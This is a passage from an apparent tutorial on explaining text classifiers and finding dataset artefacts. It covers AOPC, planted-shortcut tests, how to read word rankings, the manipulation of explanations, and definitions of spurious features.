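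The most important difference between the two studies is probably which words they delete. Van der Linden and colleagues delete the k words in each document that rank highest globally, even if the best of them ranks only 5,000th overall. Mor and colleagues delete only words on the global top-k list, so a document that contains none of them is unchanged.

This difference alone can reverse the result. Suppose a classifier assigns 100 reviews to a class. All of them contain "the", which has no influence, but Anchor wrongly marks it as an anchor in five. Ten contain "refund", which is an anchor in nine. Each of the other 90 contains a rare word that appears in no other review, such as "lavender", and that word is an anchor. Deleting "refund" or one of the rare words lowers the probability of the class by 0.4.

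The average puts the rare words first (1.00), then "refund" (0.90) and "the" (0.05). The square root puts "refund" first (3.00), then "the" (2.24) and the rare words (1.00). The mean falls in probability are:

| Test | Average | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one word from every review | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Remove only the global top two | 0.008 | 0.04 |

The average does ten times better in the first test and five times worse in the second, with the same classifier and anchors. Both studies can therefore be right, but this explanation is only an inference. Neither group ran the other's test or tried the other's local method, so we don't know how much each difference contributed to their results.

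The number of classes also affects which function works better. In the 2019 study, the average was slightly ahead of the entropy-weighted function with two classes but behind it with twenty. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a word that is important for one topic gets low scores in documents on the other nineteen, which lowers its average.

The 2024 version is the more relevant test for someone who plans to read a list of twenty words, because it measures the effect of those words. However, it favours common words. If an artefact occurs in 1% of the documents and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.5, the mean changes by only 0.005, so a list can have an excellent AOPC and still omit the artefact the analyst is looking for.

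Deletion also creates strange text. A classifier that reads "Bought this for, my niece was thrilled" may respond to the broken sentence rather than to the missing "Christmas". Nor does a small fall prove that a word was unimportant, since the remaining words may have been enough for the same prediction. Atanasova and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models stayed confident after researchers removed all but a few words, which looked like nonsense.

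### Planting a shortcut

AOPC can compare two rankings, but it can't compare either with the right answer, because nobody knows exactly which words a classifier uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by creating the right answer themselves:

1. They choose a rule, such as "the token #0 means class 0 and the token #1 means class 1". Neither token occurs in the original data.
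2. They copy random examples, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the rule, whatever the text says. These examples make the dataset 20% larger.
3. They train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. They test both on examples that all contain the planted tokens. The first should get almost everything right and the second should do no better than chance.
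5. They run each explanation method on the first classifier and count how many of the planted tokens are among the highest-scoring ones.

The fourth step shows that the classifiers rely on the planted shortcut. The BERT classifiers trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on every planted test set, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Training on mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, so the classifiers had learned the shortcut along with the real task.

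Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In the second, "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if a third special token is also present. In the third, "#0" and "#1" are both present, and whichever comes first decides the label. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that such a token alone didn't mark an example as artificial.

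The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the IMDB film reviews, the longest texts in the study.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
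| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A gradient assigns each token a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its embedding, which the analyst has to reduce to one score. Taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) works very well for BERT, but taking the mean works badly, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out.

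Integrated Gradients is just as sensitive to its settings. For the single token in the IMDB reviews, it found 99% with BERT's mask token as the reference input and 28% with the padding token. LIME needs enough samples, as its result for the ordered pair on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 variants per text to 0.70 with 1,000. Increasing the number to 3,000 added only 0.01.

Such details may explain why studies disagree. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) also planted single tokens, in the SST-2 film sentences, and their gradient methods found only 12% to 13% of them. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low rate to the use of the mean, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their own version with the mean found 41% on the same task.

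A method that finds single tokens may also miss half of a two-token rule. On the LSTM, the score for gradient length fell from 1.00 to about 0.5, as it would if the method always found one token of the pair and missed the other.

These results come from a single training run per setting, and the rules are cleaner than the patterns in real data, where an artefact at best predicts the label most of the time. The study also leaves out Anchor, so it doesn't show whether the "Christmas" result is trustworthy. A developer could repeat the procedure with Anchor. The main drawback is that this requires training a new copy of the classifier, and Anchor might work better on the copy than on the original.

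### Testing the combined scores

A method can find the planted tokens in each document and still rank words poorly if the aggregation loses those tokens. Ebert and colleagues tested the aggregated result, but they used clusters of documents instead of a word list.

Researchers planted a two-token rule in SST-2. The words "COMMON" and "CLASS_0" together determined one label, and "COMMON" and "CLASS_1" together determined the other. They also inserted one of the three words by itself into a quarter of the original sentences without changing the label. After checking that BERT followed the rule every time, they sorted all the test sentences it assigned to class 0 into three clusters according to their highest-scoring tokens. One cluster contained all 227 planted sentences and nothing else, so precision and recall were both 1.00.

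Clustering the sentences by BERT's internal summary vector, the list of numbers from which the classifier makes its decision, worked equally well without using any explanation scores. Clustering by simple word-and-class statistics did much worse. The best resulting cluster contained 226 of the planted sentences, but 78% of the sentences in it were ordinary ones.

The experiment therefore shows that clustering by explanation scores can recover a planted rule, but not that the scores are necessary. The stronger evidence for the scores comes from real data, where they isolated the numeric ratings in IMDB reviews and the summary vector did not. The test was also fairly easy for the method. Ebert and colleagues chose the gradient's length because it had already done best at finding planted tokens in BERT, including in SST-2.

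### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The researchers in both tests knew what they were looking for. "#0" at the top of a list counts as a success because they had put it in the data. An analyst with a real dataset has to notice a suspicious word among ordinary ones, and "Christmas" is much easier to overlook than "#0".

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined this problem for image classifiers, in work that Bastings and colleagues cite as close to their own. Their conclusion is the title of their 2022 paper, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. (Post hoc explanations are computed after training, as in all the methods here.) The problem may be less severe for text, because a ranking at least identifies a word, whereas a highlighted patch of an image can contain several features. But someone still has to realise that the word shouldn't be there.

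The best-known success with text, Ebert and colleagues' finding that BERT was using numeric ratings, is weaker evidence than it seems because two other groups had already noticed the pattern by reading IMDB reviews. Ebert and colleagues also found an automatically generated template in Wikipedia comments, which is more encouraging because they don't mention anyone having found it before.

A blind version of the planted test would be more informative. A colleague could tie a word to a label in some copies of the data and leave the others unchanged. The word should be an ordinary one like "Tuesday", because "#0" would be obvious in the ranking. The analyst would then read the ranking for each copy and say which word, if any, looks wrong. The unchanged copies would show how often the analyst raises a false alarm.

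### Different runs, different words

Rönnqvist and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier 100 times and looked for words that came up consistently in the unfiltered lists. To collect 100 words per class that passed their 70% consistency threshold, they had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. No word passed for the class of spoken texts. The classifiers were also bad at recognising that class, so they may have learned few consistent cues for it.

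Consistent accuracy doesn't guarantee a consistent word ranking. Informational texts had the most consistent F1 score of any class (a measure that combines precision and recall), with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but their unfiltered list began with one-off words like "lollies". A linear support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than XLM-R, produced more repeatable word lists. After filtering, its top 100 words appeared in 92% of the runs on average, compared with 74% for XLM-R.

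Part of this instability comes from the design of the experiment. Each run scores words in a different third of the texts, so a word that occurs in only one text appears in about 33 runs out of 100 and can't pass a 70% threshold, however consistently the classifiers treat it. A word has to occur in about three texts to appear in 70% of the runs. The figure of 22,940 therefore partly reflects the number of rare words.

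Some differences between runs may also be real, because two training runs can produce classifiers that rely on different words. A faithful method should then give different rankings. To test this, Atanasova and colleagues train several models from different random starts and measure how much each pair's internal activations and explanations differ on each document. If the method is faithful, the explanations should differ most where the activations do, which they check with a rank correlation. They include untrained models with random weights so that some pairs are very different.

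An auditor who has only one classifier can't do this but can still rerun the explanation method. Anchor and LIME sample at random, so their scores change slightly between runs. Mor and colleagues repeated their measurements with five random seeds. It also helps to build the ranking separately on two halves of the documents and compare the lists. A word that appears on only one list may be there because of a few unusual texts.

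### Manipulated explanations

People can also change explanations on purpose. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that replaces words with near-synonyms to change the scores as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. It first masks each word in turn to find which ones affect the explanation most. Starting with those, it tries up to 15 replacements for each, all with the same part of speech, and keeps the one that changes the scores most. It stops once it has replaced a set share of the words, 40% at most.

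In one film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage", and the correlation between the old and new word scores was only 0.18. In a news item about an American military base in Romania, the classifier's confidence in the "World" category fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation was −0.07. One of the replacements in that item was "Clinton" for "Rumsfeld", which are not synonyms.

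Ivankay and colleagues tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention on five datasets and six types of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa. The attack worked on every combination, although attention scores in transformers were somewhat more robust. They conclude that the explanations are unfaithful because the explanations change while the prediction stays the same. This assumes that the same prediction comes from the same reasoning, but Atanasova and colleagues point out that the reasoning can differ. If replacing "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton" changes how a classifier arrives at "World", a faithful explanation should change too. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that explanations are fragile than that they are wrong.

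Ivankay and colleagues didn't test whether it can distort a ranking. Changes that differ between documents would probably partly cancel out over thousands of documents. A fixed substitution list seems more dangerous. The researchers made one for each dataset from the replacements the program made most often, such as "decent" for "good" and "cinematographic" for "movie". Applying the list changed the word scores considerably, even though it requires no access to the classifier.

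A company under audit could apply such a list to the documents it gives the auditor, which would shift the scores of the same words wherever they appear. An auditor who reads a few of the documents should notice unnatural phrases such as "a decent cinematographic". The simplest protection is for auditors to collect the documents themselves.

### What a word list leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful ranking can't represent some of the rules that a classifier may learn. Ebert and colleagues list several for their own method, which also apply to word rankings:

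- Word order. With the ordered-pair rule, "#0" before "#1" means one class and "#1" before "#0" means the other. Both tokens would rank highly for both classes, and the two lists could be identical.
- Length. If the spam reviews in a dataset are mostly shorter than the honest ones, the classifier may use length as a shortcut, and no word on the list would correspond to it.
- Position. A word may matter only at the start of a document. The aggregation adds up all its occurrences and loses this information.
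- Parts of the input. In natural language inference, a model may look only at the second sentence and ignore the first. A list of influential words doesn't show which sentence they came from.

A ranking only partly reflects how the model uses combinations of words. With the "COMMON" and "CLASS_0" rule, a ranking might contain both words, but the analyst couldn't tell from it that neither works without the other. The same goes for "3", "out", "of" and "10" in the film reviews. Clustering does better because it records which words have high scores in the same document, although it ignores their order.

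An analyst can look for these rules without any explanation method. Shuffling the words of each document and counting how many predictions change gives a rough measure of how much word order matters. To check for length, the analyst can train a simple classifier on the number of words alone. If it does much better than chance, the dataset has an artefact that a word ranking will never list. Only an experiment on the original classifier can show whether that classifier uses the artefact.

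### Large language models as classifiers

Developers now often replace classifiers like these with a large language model, fine-tuning it on labelled examples or describing the classes in a prompt.

Ebert and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to newer models, because most of these are transformers like BERT and the approach depends mainly on having faithful scores. But faithful scores are hard to get. The method that did best on BERT in the planted-shortcut test missed half of the two-token rules on the LSTM, and Bastings and colleagues warn that models of a different size or depth may also give different results. A method that did well on BERT is therefore worth trying on a large language model, but it still needs to be tested there.

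Comparing a new method with an old one isn't a substitute for checking the ranking against the model. *PLEX* often agrees with LIME, for example, but that is reassuring only if LIME's explanations of large language models are accurate.

The tests need some changes for a model that works from a prompt. There is no training set in which to plant a token, but a developer can plant one in the prompt's labelled examples, confirm that it changes the predictions, and check whether the ranking includes it. This tests whether the method can find something the model picked up from the prompt, which may be easier or harder than finding something from its pretraining. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, AOPC isn't available, and the nearest equivalent is the share of labels that change when the top-ranked words are removed. Rewording the prompt's description of "spam" might also change which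 words matter, so an analyst should rebuild the ranking after any such edit.

### A checklist

Before reading anything into a ranking, an analyst can run these checks, starting with the cheapest:

- Print the number of documents behind each top word. Distrust any word that has fewer than about five.
- Build the list again with a new random seed and on each half of the documents. If more than a few words change, the order of the rest probably means little.
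- Compute AOPC for the list, for random words, and for a list made by counting predictions alone. A ranking that doesn't clearly beat the counts isn't worth the extra computation.
- Repeat the ranking with a second local method. Where only one method finds a word, test the word directly on the classifier.
- Shuffle the words in each document. If many predictions change, single words are only part of the explanation.
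- Plant a single token and then a two-token rule in a copy of the data, retrain, and confirm that the classifier uses them. If the planted tokens don't reach the top k, a list with nothing suspicious on it is no evidence that the data are clean.
- Ask who chose the documents and the settings. A list from the party under audit needs an independent rerun.

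## Reading the ranking for dataset artefacts

Once a ranking has passed these checks, the analyst has to decide which words are suspicious. A few are clearly artefacts, such as the header word "Posting" in a classifier of religious views, but most are ambiguous. "Christmas", for example, may be real evidence of spam or an accident of how the reviews were collected. The analyst can't tell which from the ranking alone and has to go back to the documents.

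### A reading procedure

These steps should work for most datasets:

1. Take the top ten or twenty words for each class, with stop words left in.
2. Ask of each word whether it should settle the label, or at least count towards it, for a competent reader.
3. If the answer is "no" or "not sure", open about twenty documents in which the word scored high, and a few from the other class that also contain it.
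4. Describe the pattern precisely enough for someone else to search for it, such as "the review gives a grade out of ten".
5. Count the pattern in each class, separately for the training and test data.
6. Find out how it got there, starting with the labelling instructions, the sources of the texts and their dates.

An analyst may need to read the documents to see why a harmless-looking word is a problem. When Ventura and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 400 IMDB film reviews, "book" stood out among the words for the negative class. They looked through the reviews and found that films based on books tended to get negative comments, often because the book was more detailed. Reviewers on other film sites probably have the same habit, so "book" is not strictly a dataset artefact, but it is still a poor reason to classify a review as negative.

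The count in step 5 also helps to estimate how much the pattern inflates test accuracy:

inflation = s · (a − b)

Here s is the share of test documents that contain the pattern, a is the classifier's accuracy on them, and b is its accuracy on the same documents with the pattern removed. If 10% of the documents contain the pattern and removing it lowers accuracy on them from 99% to 79%, the pattern adds two percentage points to overall accuracy.

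Some evidence suggests that explanations help people name a pattern a classifier has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. But the students had all taken a machine-learning course, and a snowy background is easier to spot than one odd word among twenty.

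### Praise as a sign of spam

In the toy reviews, the problem is the whole list, which could have come from a sentiment lexicon (a list of positive and negative words). It has "great", "love" and "fun" on one side and "broke", "waste" and "disappointed" on the other. Even the seemingly neutral "thought" fits the pattern. Mor and colleagues found that 80% of its occurrences were in non-spam reviews, typically where a customer had thought the product would be better.

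It is hard to say whether such words should count towards the label, since people are bad at recognising fake reviews by reading them. Praise arguably should count, because paid reviewers have a reason to write it. The web page *Opinion Spam Detection* points out that positive reviews can bring a business significant financial gains. However, satisfied customers also write "great" and "love". If the labels separated fake reviews from honest ones, we would expect at least a few words on the lists to be unrelated to satisfaction.

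The next step is to find out who assigned the labels, and how. Mor and colleagues don't explain this. They took the data from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, where the uploader's account name is "naveedhn". This resembles the name of Naveed Hussain, a researcher on review spam. *Detecting Spam Review through Spammer's Behavior Analysis* (Hussain, Mirza and Hussain, 2019) uses reviewers' behaviour to detect spam. The connection is circumstantial, but it adds some weight to the guess that the labels came from a behavioural score.

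Such a score may have included the reviewer's star ratings. If so, the label would partly reflect satisfaction, and a classifier could predict it from words of praise without learning anything about deception. In the phone-accessories reviews, class and star rating have a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that something like this happened.

Test accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. A classifier could score very well on them and still accept a fake complaint about a competitor's toy, or flag a delighted grandmother. (If the classes are swapped, it would make the opposite mistakes.)

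An analyst with the star ratings could check this in an afternoon. One test is to predict the label from the rating alone. If that works nearly as well as the text classifier, the task is mostly sentiment analysis. Another is to compare the classifier's accuracy on five-star reviews with that of always guessing the more common label among them. A classifier that detects spam should beat that baseline even when all the reviews are positive.

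### "Hand" in the coronavirus tweets

In the coronavirus tweets, the word with the most impact for the positive class is "hand", as in "hand sanitizer". It ranks ahead of "like", "help" and "good", though it isn't an obviously positive word. The ten highest-ranked words for the negative class also include an unexpected one, "crude", which Mor and colleagues use in a sentence about oil prices.

One explanation is that these words reflect the news of the time. People may have mentioned hand sanitizer mainly when giving advice or thanking a shop for stocking it, and crude oil mainly when prices were collapsing. The test tweets come from the same collection, so learning these associations raises a classifier's test score. The classifier could do worse on tweets from a later period, when "hand sanitizer" might appear mostly in complaints about the smell.

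The labels could also be at fault. Apart from "hand", the top words for the positive class look like entries in a sentiment lexicon. They include "free", "well" and "positive", which express no good feeling in many tweets. During a pandemic, "positive" often describes a test result. If a program had labelled the tweets by looking up words in a lexicon, it might have labelled "tested positive" as positive and "crude oil" as negative. Test accuracy would then measure how well the classifier reproduces the program's labels, including the wrong ones.

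Mor and colleagues say only that the tweets fall into five sentiment classes, which fits either explanation. To decide between them, an analyst could search the tweets for "tested positive" and read their labels. If many of these tweets are labelled positive but contain nothing cheerful, a program probably assigned the labels.

### Grades in film reviews

Counting an artefact needs care. To find ratings in IMDB reviews, Ebert and colleagues wrote search patterns for phrases such as "4 / 10", "two stars" and "give it a 7", and had to exclude lookalikes such as "my top 10 of" and "at 1 point". They found ratings in at least 12% of reviews, spread evenly over the training and test data and over both classes.

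A rating such as "4 / 10" gives away the label, so the classifier can ignore the rest of the review. But the effect on test accuracy is probably small. Ebert and colleagues' BERT classifier was right on 93% of the test reviews. Even if it was right on all of the 12% that contain ratings, it must have been right on about 92% of the others, since 0.12 · 1 + 0.88 · 0.92 ≈ 0.93. If the rated reviews would be about as easy as the rest without their ratings, the artefact adds at most one percentage point to the accuracy.

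A list of the words most strongly correlated with each class would not show these ratings. A common measure for such lists is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

This compares how often the word and the class occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The following counts are invented, for a dataset in which half the reviews are negative:

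| Word or phrase | Reviews containing it | Of these, negative | PMI with "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 500 | 450 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.18 |
| 3 / 10 | 200 | 200 | 0.69 |

The phrase "3 / 10" is a perfect predictor here, but a list of single words doesn't contain it. The token "3" also occurs in "3 hours long" and "Toy Story 3", which lowers its score. The tokens "/" and "10" score even lower because they appear in both good and bad ratings. All three rank far below "awful" and dozens of similar words.

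Clustering reveals the ratings because it compares whole documents. Ebert and colleagues represent each review as a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. They keep the explanation scores of the five highest-scoring words, set the rest to zero, and scale the list to unit length. The k-means algorithm then groups reviews with similar lists.

Suppose a review's five top words all have the same score. Two reviews that share "3", "/" and "10" have a similarity of 3/5, while two that share only "terrible" have a similarity of 1/5. Reviews that contain the rating therefore cluster together, even if none of its three tokens would rank near the top of a flat list.

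Almost every review in the numeric cluster contained a rating (a precision of 0.98), but the cluster included only half of the 245 rated reviews in the sample (a recall of 0.50). Most of the others had at most one digit among their top five tokens and were scattered across other clusters. Using the cluster's size to measure the artefact would therefore underestimate it by half, so it is better to count rated reviews with a text search once the cluster has been used to find the pattern.

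The explanation method matters more than the number of clusters. With twenty clusters instead of five, precision stayed at 0.98 and recall fell only to 0.47. When Ebert and colleagues used Integrated Gradients in place of gradient length, precision fell to 0.13, hardly better than picking reviews at random.

### Template comments on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia Toxicity dataset consists of comments by Wikipedia editors, about 10% of them labelled toxic. Ebert and colleagues plotted 10,000 comments on a map that places those with similar top words close together, and noticed a dense group of non-toxic ones. They picked a comment in the middle of the group and found that software had generated all its nearest neighbours from the template "redirect talk:" plus a page title. Such comments make up almost 1% of the training data and more than 1% of the test set.

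The templated comments hardly change the test accuracy. A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would get them right anyway, so the template can add only about a tenth of a point. The greater problem is that they are useless as examples of how civil people write, because a program produced them by filling in page titles. They also make the false-alarm rate slightly lower than it would be on comments written by people.

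PMI again misses the pattern, since neither "redirect" nor "talk" is strongly associated with the non-toxic class on its own. This may be partly because even a perfect predictor of the majority class gets a low PMI in an unbalanced dataset. When 90% of comments are non-toxic, a word that never occurs in a toxic comment has a PMI of only log(1/0.9), or 0.11, with the non-toxic class. A word found only in toxic comments has a PMI of log(1/0.1), or 2.30, with the toxic class.

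### Newsgroup headers

The newsgroup posts from the 2016 LIME paper contain artefacts that mislead developers about which model is better. Besides "Posting", the classifier relied on the header words "Host" and "Re". Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many of these features from the data by hand. They tested both classifiers on held-out newsgroup posts and on 1,638 web pages, half about each of the two subjects.

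| Classifier | Newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The suspicious features raised the score by 5.4 points on the newsgroup test and lowered it by 11.7 points on the web pages. A developer who compared only the newsgroup scores would have chosen the worse classifier. When crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions, most picked the better one, which was trained on cleaned data.

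The cleaned classifier still loses almost 20 points on the web pages. Some artefacts may have survived the cleaning, but web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in length and style, so we can't attribute the whole gap to artefacts.

### Negation in natural language inference

In natural language inference, researchers found dataset artefacts by counting words in the data, without explaining a model. To build the SNLI and MNLI datasets, crowd workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote three new ones: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 67%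 of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common class.

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" ranked words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, adding 100 to every count to keep rare words from the top. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" indicated that the sentence contradicted the premise. "Animal" and "outdoors" indicated that it followed from the premise, and "tall", "sad" and "because" indicated that it might or might not be true. A competent reader would need to see the premise before judging that a sentence containing "never" contradicts it.

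Crowd workers probably caused these artefacts by taking shortcuts. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and an easy way to write a sentence that may or may not be true is to add a reason or an adjective. The SNLI instructions may have made this worse. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as a model answer for entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of that class. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, apparently because so many premises described photos of dogs.

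If this explanation is right, data made differently should lack the pattern. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) tested this with sentences made by combining questions about films with correct or incorrect answers. Negation words did not top the list for the class of sentences that don't follow, and sentence length had little or no correlation with the label.

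To see how much the artefacts inflated test scores, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples that their one-sentence classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three models from 2017 and earlier scored 86.5% on all of SNLI but only 72.7% on the hard part. On one of the MNLI test sets, it scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard part. These gaps of 13 to 14 points probably overstate the inflation, because some hard examples may be difficult for other reasons and some easy ones contain genuine cues, such as "animal" when the other sentence mentions a dog.

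Each of the top five words for contradiction in MNLI occurs in at most 7.6% of contradictions, so a top-ten list would show only a small part of what the one-sentence classifier used.

The examples that would expose the negation shortcut are also rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 1,521 MNLI training examples, out of 206,175 (0.7%), in which a sentence with a negation word follows from the premise. If the test set has the same proportions, a classifier could get every such example wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

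Deleting the examples that contain an artefact can replace it with another. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it an artefact for them.

Later models may be less affected, but the evidence is mixed. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT and RoBERTa scored about 35% on MNLI with the premise removed, no better than guessing. An older type of network reached 45%. The low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models had always seen a premise in training and may respond to a missing one by choosing the same class every time. "Never" could still sway them when the premise is present. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, which kept the premise, both models relied on most of the ten surface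 features.

### From a suspicious word to the training examples

When the documents don't explain a word's ranking, an analyst can look for the training examples that led the classifier to its prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) does this with influence functions, which use the model's gradients to estimate, without retraining, how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more.

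They checked the estimates on BERT by removing the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and retraining the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 6.0% on average for film-review sentences and 11.6% for natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% for the film-review sentences and hardly changed it for natural language inference.

For the film sentences, this method agreed with word scores, in that training examples containing a review's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence on the prediction. For natural language inference, the relationship was reversed. Han and colleagues suggest that scores for single words are of limited use when the label depends on how several words interact.

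One of their examples shows a kind of artefact that a word list would miss. The model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The most influential training pairs were about unrelated subjects, such as price caps, but the two sentences in each pair shared most of their words. The model may therefore have been responding to the overlap rather than the grammar, and no particular word would reveal this.

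Scoring 10,000 training examples for one prediction took about ten minutes on a 2018-era graphics card, so the method is better suited to examining a few puzzling predictions than a whole dataset. Han and colleagues warn that finding a pattern in the most influential examples doesn't prove that the model used it.

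## Deciding whether a high-ranked word is a shortcut

A word's rank doesn't show whether the classifier should use it. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with large weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted towards a positive review, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". On the negative side, "seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger weight than "failure".

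The share of shortcuts among the top words also varies widely between datasets. Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) asked annotators to judge which of the fifty words with the highest attention-based scores were shortcuts in each of several datasets. The annotators identified one shortcut for the SST-2 film sentences and 39 for Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Deleting all fifty words would therefore remove mostly useful words from SST-2 but mostly shortcuts from the kitchen reviews.

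### What "spurious" means

Researchers disagree about what makes a word spurious. The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two classes, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

where xᵢ is, for example, the presence of a particular word. They argue that tasks requiring an understanding of language are of this type, so any word that predicts the label by itself is spurious. This includes "amazing" in a film review, because a competent reader knows that the word can be negated or sarcastic. They accept that "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to sort reviews. Their concern is that such a system's accuracy reveals little about whether it understands language.

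The definition leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences are in one class, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected by chance. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Take a word that occurs 20 times, 12 of them in contradictions. Its z is about 2.5. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, has a z of about 5.7. After correcting for the 28,000 words tested, the threshold is roughly 5, so only the second word counts as an artefact, even though its PMI with "contradiction" is far lower.

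In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to". To see whether models pick up such slight correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that the model may treat these words differently in a real sentence.

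A definition that makes "to" spurious doesn't help much with a list of twenty words. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that these correlations differ in an important way, and uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" as an example. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine ones who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

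Eisenstein also shows that real text would rarely meet the strict definition. In his toy grammar, every sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose people negate 10% of the sentences in each class. A positive adjective then occurs in 90% of the positive sentences ("was delicious") and 10% of the negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). The adjective is a strong predictor, although nobody made a mistake in collecting the data. To stop both the verb and the adjective from predicting the label, people would have to negate exactly half the sentences in each class.

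He concludes that the artefacts worth removing are words that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the label. Counting can find the correlation, but someone who knows the task has to judge whether the label would change. Wang and Culotta use much the same criterion, calling a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label.

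"Not" is a problem for this criterion. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a premise that says a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and a hypothesis that says it "will not grow". Without "not", this would no longer be a contradiction, so even a perfect model has to use the word. Yet plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

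- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label changes if another word that fits the sentence replaces this one.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label produces the label in question.

"Spielberg" has low necessity and low sufficiency for positive sentiment, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency for contradiction, so a classifier should use it together with the context. The classifier goes wrong only if it predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency, and they admit that this arguably makes every feature spurious, since context can modify the effect of any word.

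Necessity is the more useful number for an analyst with a ranking because it determines which experiment to run. If a word should be irrelevant, the analyst can replace it and check that the prediction stays the same, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an invariance test. Replacing "not" should often change the prediction, so the same test would make a good classifier look bad. The analyst has to keep "not" in place and vary the rest of the text.

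The outcome depends heavily on which contexts the analyst chooses. Joshi and colleagues tested whether models predict entailment merely because two sentences share most of their words. RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 93.6% of non-entailment pairs with high word overlap from MNLI, but only 56.2% of similar pairs from HANS, a test set designed to expose this shortcut. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so unfamiliar grammar may explain some of the errors.

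The strict definition suits people who build benchmarks to measure language understanding. A more useful question for someone auditing a spam filter is whether the word should affect the label, and in which contexts.

### Matching similar sentences

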